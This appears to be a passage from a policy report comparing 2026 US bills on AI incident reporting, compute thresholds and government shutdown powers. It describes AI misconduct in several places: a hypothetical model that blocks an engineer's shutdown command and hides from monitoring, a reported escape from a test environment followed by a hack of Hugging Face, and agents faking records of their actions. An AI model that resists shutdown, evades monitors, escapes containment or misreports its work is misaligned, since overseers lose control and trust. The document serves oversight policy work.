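Commerce would have to inform ten congressional leaders within 48 hours of receiving such a report: the Speaker of the House, the Senate majority leader, both minority leaders and the chairs of six committees. In Moran's announcement, published by the Gladewater Mirror, one example of a case for 48-hour notice is evidence that a model can improve itself. Under the bill's text, that evidence would qualify only if it presented an imminent or ongoing risk. Commerce would have 30 days to inform the leaders of a follow-up report, but the bill sets no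 deadline for telling them about a first report that is not urgent.

To encourage candour, the bill exempts reports from public records laws and bars their use as evidence against the company that filed them. Governments could not use the information to regulate or penalise that company, except to enforce the reporting duty or to respond to a security or safety risk. The company could still be held liable for the incident if investigators proved their case with other evidence. This seems a reasonable trade-off, since a company that expects its report to be used against it in court will disclose as little as possible.

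Commerce could subpoena records to check compliance and fine a company up to $2 million for each day of a continuing violation. But the department would get no new power to stop a dangerous model. If a report described a model resisting shutdown, officials would have to persuade the developer to act or find authority in another law.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Moran's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would give such a power to the Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA. They introduced it on 23 July, the same day as the FRONTIER Act.

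The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company that owns its chips would have to use the market price instead of its own costs. "Developed" may include experiments and abandoned runs as well as the final training run. Because the threshold is in dollars, the amount of computing needed to reach it would rise as prices fell. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, but at $1 an hour it buys 100 million. Developers could then train larger models without reaching the threshold, even as better algorithms reduced the computing needed to make a dangerous one.

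A company would have duties under the bill only if it operated such a system, offered it to others through an interface or hosted service, and had, with its affiliates, at least $500 million in revenue "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means one particular model, a company that released a model in March 2027 would have no duties for it until at least January 2028, when it might already have replaced the model. The sponsors presumably meant revenue from all of a company's covered systems. Homeland Security could clarify this, and change the dollar figures, when it updates the definitions, which it would have to do within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards.

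A company would have 15 days to report after becoming aware of any of these incidents:

- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It did something that its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

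The last item is far too broad. The similar definition in S. 2938 has the same flaw but would only guide government testing, while this item would determine what companies must report and when officials may order a shutdown. The bill forgives trivial violations that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them, which would reduce the risk of fines but would not clarify which events companies must report. The list also omits the theft of weights by people and dangerous capabilities that a model has not yet used.

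All four kinds of incident count only if they happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) questioned whether the bill would cover a breach like the one at Hugging Face, which began in an internal test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", so officials could argue that the exemption ended when the agents escaped that environment. But a company would rely on the phrase "other structured testing", which the bill does not define, to claim the exemption.

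Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop running a system, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring milder options, such as slowing a system, disabling one capability or switching customers to an earlier version. If the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that an incident had occurred, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, he or she could order any proportionate action. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, and the department would check that it had complied.

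The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, within 60 days of the order. The AI Kill Switch Act would therefore give the company quicker access to a judge than the FRONTIER Act offers during a provisional order, but it does not require a hearing before the order or set an expiration date for it.

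Violations would carry penalties of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day if connected with an emergency order. The $20 million maximum is twice the FRONTIER Act's maximum for each violation of an order.

Lieu argues that the government needs this power because in June it had to improvise. On 12 June, the Commerce Department issued an export control directive that led to the shutdown of Anthropic's two most powerful models, after officials concluded that the models' safeguards were too weak to prevent catastrophic cyber incidents. Lieu calls this a "blunt trade instrument" with no defined risk thresholds and no intermediate options. But as he describes the case, officials acted because of weak safeguards, and his bill would not allow an order on that ground because it requires an incident to have happened first.

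The reporting deadline is also too long for a bill that grants an emergency power. A developer could lose control of a system on 1 March and still meet the deadline by reporting it on 16 March. Homeland Security could act sooner if it found out some other way, but the company would usually know first. Moran's June bill has a deadline less than half as long and requires faster reports for urgent cases. The July bill needs at least the same rule.

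Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends in January, when he joins the House Democratic leadership. Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November that the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee.

### Are incident reports enough?

The usual argument for reporting only incidents is that it places little burden on companies. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who supports Moran's June bill, said it would give the government "a reliable window" into dangerous capabilities without telling companies how to innovate. Burden is a good argument against compulsory audits or a licence, but a weaker one against routine reports. The quarterly reports that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have required roughly two or three full-time employees across all the affected companies, an expense that companies spending $100 million on computing can afford.

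A better argument is that incident reports contain more useful information. Officials can get a rough idea of how capable a model may be from a notice that a company plans to use 10^26 operations. They can learn about a specific failure, and perhaps how to prevent the next one, from a report that the finished model copied its weights to another machine. Other developers could learn from that report too, but neither House bill requires the government to share the lessons. Krishnan reported that Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, asked at a Senate hearing in September for more public information about incidents, partly so that others could learn from them. Confidential reports to an agency would not make that information public unless officials published a summary.

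The design's main weakness is that the company decides whether there is anything to report. In a 15 September letter, ten House members, including Lieu, wrote that Congress cannot rely on "self-selected public reporting of incidents of concern", according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*. They were criticising voluntary disclosure, and a legal duty with large fines would be a clear improvement. But a company would still judge whether a model had "deceived" its operators or merely made a mistake, and neither bill specifies whose knowledge starts the reporting period. An engineer might notice something strange in the logs weeks before the legal department concludes that the company "knows" about an incident.

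An honest company may also fail to report an incident because it did not notice it or because its own records conceal it. Painter told senators that AI agents do too much work, too quickly, for people to supervise in detail, so companies use other AI systems to monitor them. The independent review of OpenAI's agents found faked records of the agents' actions in about 7% of the transcripts examined, though the reviewers described the faking as small-scale.

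Officials also couldn't tell whether a missing incident report meant that nothing had happened or that nobody had looked, whereas they can see when a quarterly report is late. A developer that tested its models less would find fewer capabilities to report. Moran could reduce this problem by requiring a minimum set of tests and a regular signed statement that the company had reported everything it found. Both requirements would make the bill more burdensome, but without them the most careful developers would probably file the most reports and look the most dangerous.

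Even a prompt and honest report may come too late. If someone steals a model's weights, a report can help officials trace the thief or warn likely targets, but it cannot get the weights back. Incident reports therefore work better as an addition to routine reporting or testing than as a substitute.

### Related bills in the Senate

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* on 21 July with no cosponsors, according to AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would make incident reporting voluntary. Companies, researchers and others could send reports to NIST, which would publish suitable cases in an anonymised database after consulting the developer. If companies took part, the public would learn more from this bill than from the House bills, but companies with the most embarrassing incidents would have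 the least reason to take part.

Warner would instead require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before releasing it. A developer that did not would have seven days after a warning to withdraw the model and provide access, or face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. The agency could therefore examine a model before any incident, but it would still have no access to models that developers kept for internal use.

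The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, introduced on 2 June by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, is closer to Moran's approach. It defines "covered incidents" for companies that supply frontier models to the Defense Department. These include stolen weights, corrupted training data, attempts by foreign adversaries to infiltrate a developer, and worrying model behaviour that the company had not already disclosed to the department. The Secretary of Defense could add any incident that required "timely notice". The definition covers spying and sabotage more broadly than either House bill's does, but it applies only to military suppliers.

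Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) describes a bill from Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, that would create an exemption from antitrust law, which normally restricts cooperation between competitors. Companies could share information about AI security risks or agree to delay a high-risk model, but they would have to give written notice first. Such a notice could show that several developers considered a model too dangerous to release. A company that delayed its own model without consulting anyone would not need the exemption, so it would have no reason to give notice.

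In September, the Senate's main negotiators, Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, were considering a broader "duty of care", according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters story in Ya Libnan. The Secretary of Commerce could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test their products. Officials would not have to wait for a company to decide that an incident had occurred, but they would need another way to find out which models to ask about.

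## Which developers would each threshold catch?

An agency can ask about a model only if the law covers its developer. Three of the bills start with the same threshold, more than 10^26 training operations, but each adds different conditions. The other two House bills base the threshold on the cost of computing or let an agency set it.

| Bill | Training compute | Facility capacity | AI spending | Revenue | Other conditions |
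|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 (2024) | More than 10^26 operations | 10^20 operations per second, for data-centre owners | None | None | General-purpose or built for a dangerous field; accessible to US users |
| S. 2938 (2025) | More than 10^26 operations | None | None | None | Meant for interstate or foreign commerce |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | More than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | None | Upper tiers only: at least $1 billion or $10 billion over 36 months | Upper tiers only: more than $50 million or $5 billion over 36 months | General-purpose |
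| AI Kill Switch Act (2026) | Computing worth more than $100 million | None | None | At least $500 million in the previous calendar year | Offered to others through an interface or hosted service |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (2026) | Left to Commerce | None | None | None | "Capability or other thresholds" set by Commerce |

### What 10^26 operations cost

Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, about three times as many as Nvidia's A100. Suppose also that it averages 40% of that speed, because chips spend much of a training run waiting for data, and that it rents for $2 an hour. These are round numbers, and real ones vary with the chip, the software and the rental contract.

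1. At 40% of its maximum speed, the chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, or 1.44 × 10^18 an hour.
2. Dividing 10^26 by that hourly figure gives about 69 million chip-hours.
3. A cluster of 20,000 chips would need about 3,470 hours, or 145 days.
4. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $139 million.

This model would meet the computing test in the AI Kill Switch Act. At these prices, $100 million would buy 7.2 × 10^25 operations, so the test would cover somewhat smaller models than the other bills do. If the rental price fell below $1.44 an hour, the same run would cost less than $100 million and the model would no longer meet the test. The Secretary of Homeland Security would determine the market price, so whether a model near the threshold is covered could depend on the Secretary's estimate.

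The two tests may also count different work. The 10^26 figure applies to the training of a particular model, while the Kill Switch Act counts the computing used to develop a system, which may include experiments. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big AI companies use a lot of computing power on experiments to find the best training methods before a long run. Suppose a company spends $60 million on experiments and $60 million on the final run. The $120 million total would meet the Kill Switch Act's threshold if experiments count, but the final run would use only about 4.3 × 10^25 operations, less than half the threshold in the other bills.

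### How many chips make a covered data centre?

S. 5616 measures a data centre by its "theoretical maximum" speed, so the 40% in the example does not apply. That maximum depends on numerical precision, the number of bits a chip uses for each number in a calculation. Shorter numbers are less exact but faster to process. The bill counts "integer or floating-point operations" without stating a precision.

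Suppose the example chip reaches 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, and its speed doubles each time the length of the numbers halves.

| Precision | Operations per second per chip | Chips needed for 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1 × 10^15 | 100,000 |
| 8-bit | 2 × 10^15 | 50,000 |
| 4-bit | 4 × 10^15 | 25,000 |

The owner of a site with 60,000 chips would have to report it under an 8-bit count but not under a 16-bit count. "Theoretical maximum" suggests using the chip's fastest mode, which would cover the most sites. An owner could argue that nobody trains a large model in that mode, so its speed is not a useful measure of what the site can do. The sponsors could have avoided this argument by specifying a precision.

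The 20,000-chip cluster would not meet the facility test at any of the three precisions, even though it could train a covered model in under five months. A cluster of 100,000 chips could train one in 29 days, but an agency that relied on the facility test would miss a developer willing to train for longer on a smaller cluster.

Precision also affects the cost of training. An 8-bit operation counts towards 10^26 just as a 16-bit one does. If the company in the example could do its whole run with 8-bit numbers at twice the speed, it would need half the chip-hours and pay about $69 million. The run would still exceed 10^26 operations, but the model would no longer meet the Kill Switch Act's test.

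### Three invented developers

Consider three companies, all using the example chips and prices:

- **A rich laboratory** trained a general-purpose model with 5 × 10^26 operations and sells access to it in the United States. Over 36 months it had $20 billion in revenue and spent $30 billion on AI. The model earned $8 billion last year. The laboratory owns a data centre with 150,000 chips.
- **A start-up** trained a general-purpose model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations on rented chips and sells it online. Over 36 months it spent $1.5 billion of its investors' money on AI but had only $20 million in revenue.
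- **A fine-tuning firm** downloaded an open model that another company had trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. It used another 10^24 operations, or 0.5% more, to adapt the model for chemistry, and it sells the result to American drug companies for a few million dollars a year.

| Test | Laboratory | Start-up | Fine-tuning firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616, models | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| S. 5616, data centres | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
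| S. 2938 | Covered | Covered | Covered if its changes are substantial |
| FRONTIER Act | Top tier | Lowest tier | Lowest tier or not covered |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Depends on Commerce | Depends on Commerce | Probably covered only if its changes make the model meet a threshold |

The start-up's duties vary the most between bills. Under the two Senate bills, it would have the same duties for its model as the laboratory, which has a thousand times its revenue. S. 5616 would also make the laboratory report its data centre. Under the Kill Switch Act, the start-up would have no duties because it earns far less than $500 million, even though its training run would cost about $167 million at the assumed price. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would have only the duties of the lowest tier, because it meets the $1 billion spending test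 for a large developer but not the $50 million revenue test. Obernolte said in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* that the bill focuses on "the largest developers and most advanced models". That is accurate for the audits and licensed assessors, but this start-up would still have to publish model reports and report serious incidents.

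A threshold is hard to apply to a model that two companies made, as the fine-tuning firm shows. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model's total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning. The chemistry model's total is therefore 2.01 × 10^26 operations, which makes it a frontier model. But the bill defines a frontier developer as an entity that trained such a model "using" that much computing power, and the firm itself used only 10^24 operations. The summary from Trahan's office describes a frontier developer as any entity that has trained such a model, which suggests that the firm is included. On that reading, the bill would cover every small company that fine-tunes a large enough open model.

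The choice between these readings would matter more if the original model were just below the threshold. If one company trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another added 2 × 10^25, the total would pass the 10^26 threshold. Neither company would be responsible for the finished model if only its own operations counted. Counting the total would place the duties on the second company, which did less than a fifth of the computation but was the only one to produce a frontier model. A sensible compromise would be to count the total but exempt companies that contributed less than some minimum share.

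S. 2938 covers firms that modify a model only if the modification is substantial, but it also covers anyone who "owns" an advanced system meant for commerce. A firm that fine-tunes another developer's model has a copy of it and sells its own version, so an official could argue that the firm is an owner however small its changes. The firm would reply that it only has a licence to use someone else's work.

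The AI Incident Reporting Act has the best rule for companies that fine-tune a model. It would cover them if the Secretary of Commerce determined that their changes caused the model to meet a threshold. A small amount of training that gave a harmless model dangerous skills in chemistry would count, but teaching it to write in a company's style would not. If someone removed the safeguards from a model that already met a threshold, the rule might not cover them, because the model qualified before the change. The bill allows the Secretary to address this by basing some thresholds on the risk a model presents as well as its capabilities.

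The Kill Switch Act could also cover a company that hasn't trained any AI models. It applies to a business that operates a covered system, or a product incorporating one, if the business also offers the technology to others and earns enough from it. A large cloud company reselling another developer's model might qualify. Universities and others that use or share a system only for academic, personal or non-commercial purposes would be exempt.

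### How many models exceed 10^26 operations?

Nobody outside the companies has a reliable count. Epoch AI published a list of 33 models that it believes took at least 10^25 operations to train, but only two have an estimate above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, a figure Epoch calls speculative. Grok 4 is a third model above 10^26, but it came out after the list ends in mid-2025.

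Developers of many closed models publish too little for Epoch to calculate training compute directly, so it estimates compute from the models' scores on standard tests. It tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, predicting each one's compute from data on the others. The predictions were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10^25. If that estimate is off by up to the same factor, the true figure is between 2.9 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^26, so the model could be on either side of the threshold. Epoch's likely range for Claude Opus 4 also includes values on both sides.

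Another eight models on the list, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no figure for training compute. Epoch could not estimate it from test scores for these two because they do extra computing when answering, which improves their scores without adding to their training compute.

Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, so the main developers have probably all passed 10^26 by now. At that rate, a developer at GPT-4.5's estimated level would pass that threshold within four months. This is only an inference from an industry trend, and a company could use its computing power for experiments or serving customers instead of larger training runs.

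Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027. Notable models include those with state-of-the-art performance, many citations or a high training cost. In two less likely cases, Epoch projected about 10 such models if investment levelled off after companies finished the clusters they were already building, and about 80 if investment boomed and spread across more developers. By 2030, the main projection was 235 models, with 61 if investment levelled off and 528 if it boomed.

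These projections count models rather than reports or developers. Epoch left out unannounced models and counted all versions built on one training run as a single model. It treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one, for example, because the company made R1 by further training V3. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to publish a new report for each substantially modified model, so there could be more reports than models in Epoch's count. There would be fewer developers than models, since each leading company releases several.

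A fixed threshold would cover a growing number of older and weaker models. In Epoch's central projection, only 11 of the notable models released in 2030 would use more than a tenth of the computing power of the largest training run. Most of the 235 models above 10^26 operations would be well behind the frontier by then. Epoch concludes that regulators would have to either handle a large number of models or raise their thresholds.

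Whether to raise the thresholds depends on why the law covers frontier models. If the aim is to monitor the newest abilities before anyone understands them, the threshold should rise with the frontier. If the aim is to prevent help with biological weapons, the threshold should not rise just because better models exist. A model that could give that help in 2026 can still give it in 2030, though better defences might make it less dangerous by then.

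### Is training compute a good enough proxy?

Better algorithms are the main reason to doubt a fixed threshold. In Epoch's check of its method, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 scored like a model trained with 4.6 × 10^24 operations, although its developer had used only 1.0 × 10^24. A developer with the same advantage at a larger scale could match a typical 10^26 model with about 2.2 × 10^25. One model's result isn't enough to show that this would work, and some of the gap may be estimation error. But steady improvement in algorithms would have a larger effect. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, the rate MIRI cited, after two years the 20,000-chip cluster could match the 10^26 model in 18 days instead of 145, for about $17 million. Neither the bills with a threshold of 10^26 nor the Kill Switch Act would cover the new model.

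Distillation creates a similar gap, because a small model trained on a larger model's outputs benefits from the computing that went into the larger one. The FRONTIER Act adds up the operations on a model and on any earlier model that the developer modified to make it. A distilled model is a new model, so the larger model's operations would apparently not count. The bill's emergency orders would cover models distilled from a forbidden one, but its threshold has no similar provision.

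Reinforcement learning is easier to include, and the FRONTIER Act explicitly counts it. The Senate bills count the computing used to train a model, which should include reinforcement learning too. But much of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into having the model attempt problems, and a company might argue that these attempts are use of the model and that only the later adjustment of its weights is training.

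None of the bills would count inference-time compute, the computing a model does while answering a user, towards a threshold. This compute can make a model more capable, but it is harder to account for because it has no fixed total. The same model may answer one question in a second and work on another for days.

More training compute does not guarantee a better model. Transformer reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any other model, yet it did not perform markedly better in assessments than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. A compute threshold could therefore cover an inefficient developer and miss a more efficient rival with an equally capable model.

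The alternatives to compute thresholds also have drawbacks. Senator Warner's July 2026 bill defines a frontier model without one. Its definition covers a model, or several models working together, that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, or that someone could modify to do so. This could include a distilled model, an efficient one or a group of small ones. But a developer may not know in advance whether its model qualifies, and almost any capable model with public weights might qualify because someone could modify it. A revenue threshold would be easy to check, but revenue often comes long after a model's release.

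A developer can calculate training compute before a run starts, so a law can cover the developer before the run reaches the threshold, but only if the law counts planned compute. California's law uses the same threshold and, according to Counsel Stack's copy, covers a developer that has started training and "intends to use" that much computing power. The FRONTIER Act covers a company that has "initiated the training of" a frontier model but does not mention intent, so a company partway through a run could claim that it is not covered yet.

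Compute still seems the best single test for a reporting duty, but a bill can use more than one. The FRONTIER Act's spending tests apply only to developers that have trained or begun training a model above 10^26 operations. A rich company that trains very efficient models could therefore spend $5 billion on AI, keep every model at 9 × 10^25 operations and have no duties. The sponsors could cover such a company by applying the basic duties to any developer that exceeds either the compute threshold or a high spending threshold. They could also let the Commerce Department designate a smaller model after finding that it had dangerous capabilities.

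### Who could change the numbers?

Under the two Senate bills, the departments in charge could propose a new compute threshold, but only Congress could adopt it. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, Commerce would set its own thresholds, giving particular weight to whether a model could do the things developers must report. Homeland Security would update the Kill Switch Act's definitions every year, broadening or narrowing them after considering the burden on small businesses and the need to cover capabilities that matter to national security.

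The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to review them at least every two years, decide whether an increase was warranted and publish the reasons. An increase would take effect at least 180 days after the final rule was published, and would not cancel duties that had already arisen.

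The Under Secretary cannot lower the threshold, even when the standard for adjusting it would call for that. The thresholds are supposed to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out those that don't, taking into account advances in algorithms and hardware. Cheaper hardware brings more companies above 10^26 operations, which may be a reason to raise the threshold, but better algorithms make smaller models more dangerous, which is a reason to lower it. If the Under Secretary found that models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations had become dangerous, he or she would have to ask Congress for a new law to cover them.

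The ban on lowering the threshold would protect small companies from an agency that wanted to keep expanding its reach, but it would also make increases risky. If the Under Secretary raised the threshold to 10^27 and then discovered that models below it were dangerous, he or she might be unable to reverse the increase. Agencies can usually repeal their own rules, but a company would argue that repealing this one would lower the threshold, which the bill does not allow. A cautious official might therefore never raise it. The sponsors could fix this by allowing reductions to no lower than the original 10^26, which would let officials correct a mistake without covering anyone Congress had not chosen to cover.

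The sponsors' published copy of the bill also has a misprint in the threshold. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than "10✖26" operations. Read literally, this is 10 times 26, or 260 operations, which any working AI model would exceed. The summary from Trahan's office has 10²⁶, so the superscript was evidently lost in formatting. The same copy refers to the threshold as "subsection (l)", although the definitions in that section are numbered rather than lettered. A court would almost certainly correct both errors if they survived into law, but S. 5616 prints the number more safely, as a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

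## What would the government learn about a training run, and when?

None of the five main bills would require a developer to tell the government that it had started a training run or how many operations the run took. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report on training itself, including runs they had only planned. Under the bills, the government would get most of its information later, when a company was using a model, was about to release it, or had lost control of it.

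### One model from plan to accident

Suppose all five bills became law and the agencies wrote the rules they need. A laboratory already sells a frontier model and is large enough for every duty in the bills. The Commerce Department has designated its models under the AI Incident Reporting Act. The laboratory owns 150,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second, and trains at 40% of that speed. Its next model has this history:

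- **October:** The laboratory decides to train the model.
- **1 March:** Training starts. The run passes 10^26 operations on 20 March.
- **5 June:** Training ends after about 96 days and 5 × 10^26 operations.
- **10 June:** The laboratory's engineers start using the model to write company software.
- **1 September:** The laboratory begins selling access to the model online.
- **1 December:** A water company is using the model to run its pumps. The model blocks an engineer's command to shut it down and hides its actions from the monitoring software. A city loses its water for a day, at a cost of $20 million, but nobody is hurt.

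An agency would receive the following about the new model.

| Stage | Order 14110 | S. 5616 | S. 2938 | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Planned run and its security | Nothing | Answers, if Energy asks | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Start of training | Current run and its security | How the developer applies safety standards | Answers, if Energy asks | Nothing | Dangerous behaviour or abilities, if found | Nothing |
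| End of training | Test results; who holds the weights | As above | Answers, if Energy asks | Nothing | As above | Nothing |
| Internal use | As above | As above, if staff count as "users" | Answers, if Energy asks | Risk summary every three months; assessor's report every six | As above | Nothing |
| Release | As above | Notice and test results | Answers, if Energy asks | Public report by the day of release | As above | Nothing |
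| Accident | No accident report | No accident report | Answers, if Energy asks | Report in 72 hours, if it counts | Report in seven days | Report in 15 days, if the company has duties for this model |

The government would have learned of this model months earlier under the order than under any of the bills. The quarterly rule that Commerce later proposed covered plans for the next six months, so the laboratory would have had to disclose its October plan at least once before 1 March.

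S. 5616, S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act mention the start of training only to define who is a developer. None of them requires the developer to file anything at that point. Under S. 2938, the Energy Department could ask this laboratory about its plans, because the laboratory's older model already makes it a covered developer.

The FRONTIER Act's rule on stolen weights also has a gap. The bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so if a thief took the partly trained weights on 19 March, the laboratory could argue that it had no frontier model to report on. It might argue the same on 7 June, after training had ended, because the definition covers only models "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce" and nobody had yet used this one. A court might reject that second argument, since the bill's emergency orders apply to a model's development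 as well as its use. It would be better to define a frontier model to include one still in training.

The earliest compulsory report on this model might come under the AI Incident Reporting Act. Suppose testers find in May that an unfinished version can break into widely used software. If this could pose serious risks to national security or public safety, the laboratory would have to report it within seven days, nearly four months before the model's release. But the bill would not require that test, so a laboratory that waited until August to test the model would have nothing to report in May.

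Once the engineers start using the model, the FRONTIER Act's three-monthly summary of risks from internal use should cover it, but that summary might not be due until after the model's public release. If the laboratory filed a summary on 9 June, the next would be due on 9 September, eight days after the public could buy access to the model. The private assessor might report sooner, but its reports could also be six months apart.

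S. 5616 would produce the most useful document when a model is released, the results of a test that the government had designed. But those results would not show when the laboratory had trained the model or how many chips it had used.

The water accident would bring different responses under different bills:

- The AI Incident Reporting Act clearly covers it, because the model resisted shutdown and deceived its operators. The laboratory would have to report by 8 December if it learned of the accident on the day, or sooner if there was still a risk of serious harm.
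- The AI Kill Switch Act covers both blocking a shutdown and hiding from a monitoring system. The report would be due by 16 December. But the laboratory might have no duty to report at all if the bill's revenue test applies to each model separately, because this one earned nothing in the previous calendar year.
- The FRONTIER Act is less clear. The damage is far below $1 billion, and the bill counts deception only if the model deceives its developer, whereas this model deceived a customer. That leaves the undefined term "loss of control". If a customer's loss of control counts, the report would be due by 4 December.

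The order didn't require accident reports, so officials could have known about this model for over a year and then learned of its failure from the news. It required reports early in a model's development, while the House bills of 2026 mostly require them after something goes wrong. A complete law would need both. Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office argued in *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* that the country has had "no clear and formal mechanism to learn when something goes wrong". This is a good reason to add accident reports, but it doesn't justify leaving out the earlier ones.

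### Could an agency find out how much compute the run used?

A filing under one of the bills with a threshold of 10^26 operations would imply that the model had passed it. The agency could not tell whether the run took 1.1 × 10^26 operations or fifty times as many. Officials could get the actual figure in several ways, but would have to take the initiative:

- S. 2938 lets the Energy Department request "detailed information regarding the training", which surely includes compute.
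- S. 5616 lets the review office request additional materials once a developer has given notice that it wants to release a model.
- The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security add items to the report that a very large developer files after each private assessment. The Under Secretary could also see the assessor's supporting material on request.
- The AI Incident Reporting Act lets Commerce add items to incident reports and inspect records to check compliance.
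- The AI Kill Switch Act gives Homeland Security the power to subpoena documents. The department would probably need some figure for computing costs to decide whether the law covers a system.

The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary a way to learn how many operations a training run used, but only for the largest companies. A start-up in the lowest tier could train a model with 10^27 operations and never have to report that number to anyone.

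Order 14110 did not expressly ask for a run's total compute either, but it did ask for the computing power of large clusters, from which officials could have worked out an upper limit. This laboratory's data centre has a theoretical maximum of 1.5 × 10^20 operations a second, so in 96 days it could perform at most 1.2 × 10^27, about two and a half times the run's actual total. S. 5616 would collect only the data centre's location and its owner's name, so officials could not calculate even this rough limit from its reports.

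### The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act

The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023* (H.R. 6881) would also require a figure for compute. Representatives Don Beyer of Virginia and Anna Eshoo of California, both Democrats, introduced it on 22 December 2023 to help copyright owners enforce their rights and users make informed choices. The bill's findings mention inaccurate or biased answers given to the public and copyright lawsuits against AI companies.

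The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, would have had nine months to write disclosure rules, and companies would have had another 90 days before the rules applied. The rules would have specified what a company had to send to the FTC and what it had to publish. The commission had to consider including:

- the sources, size and composition of the training data, and how the company edited and labelled it;
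- whether the company collects data from people using the model;
- the model's intended purposes, limitations and past edits;
- its performance on standard tests, including its precautions on sensitive subjects such as medicine, elections, hiring and biological synthesis;
- the computing power used to train and operate it.

"Consider" is an important word here, because the FTC could have considered the compute figure and left it out.

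The bill covered models, generally those with at least a billion parameters, that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its rules applied to any provider whose model had more than 30,000 monthly users or produced more than 100,000 outputs a month. The output threshold works out to about 3,300 a day, so the bill would have applied to much smaller businesses than the frontier bills do.

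H.R. 6881 expired with the 118th Congress. Beyer introduced a new version, the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (H.R. 8094), on 26 March 2026 with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat. The FTC would now have to include information on compute in its rules. The sponsors raised the user threshold to 10 million a month and added three alternatives, any of which would be enough on its own: 10 million monthly downloads, more than 10^26 training operations, or high performance at risky tasks. They also dropped the findings on copyright and exempted any "fully open-source model", a term they did not define.

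Companies could withhold information to protect security or public safety, or to comply with federal law. Protecting trade secrets is not a listed reason, although the FRONTIER Act lets developers remove them from published reports. AI companies often treat their training data and compute as secret, so they would have a strong reason to ask for trade secrets to be added.

Under the 2026 bill, the laboratory in the example would have to disclose some information about its compute before it began selling the model on 1 September, six months after training started. It would not have to disclose anything if it kept the model for its own engineers, because the duty applies only to models that a company provides to others. The FTC would also receive a description of how the company monitors and responds to accidents, but no report when one happened. The sponsors designed the bill to inform customers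 about products, which it would do fairly well, but an agency could not use it to follow a training run.

### Would OpenAI have had to report the Hugging Face breach?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when a model broke out of its testing environment, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). OpenAI's models then hacked Hugging Face "without human direction", according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and said it involved two of its most advanced models. Broadband Breakfast reported that the breach used an unreleased OpenAI model and that the company disclosed it on 21 July.

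If OpenAI had learned of the breach that day, its report would have been due on 24 July under the FRONTIER Act, 28 July under the AI Incident Reporting Act, or 5 August under the AI Kill Switch Act. It would have had to report the breach only if it met the definitions in those bills.

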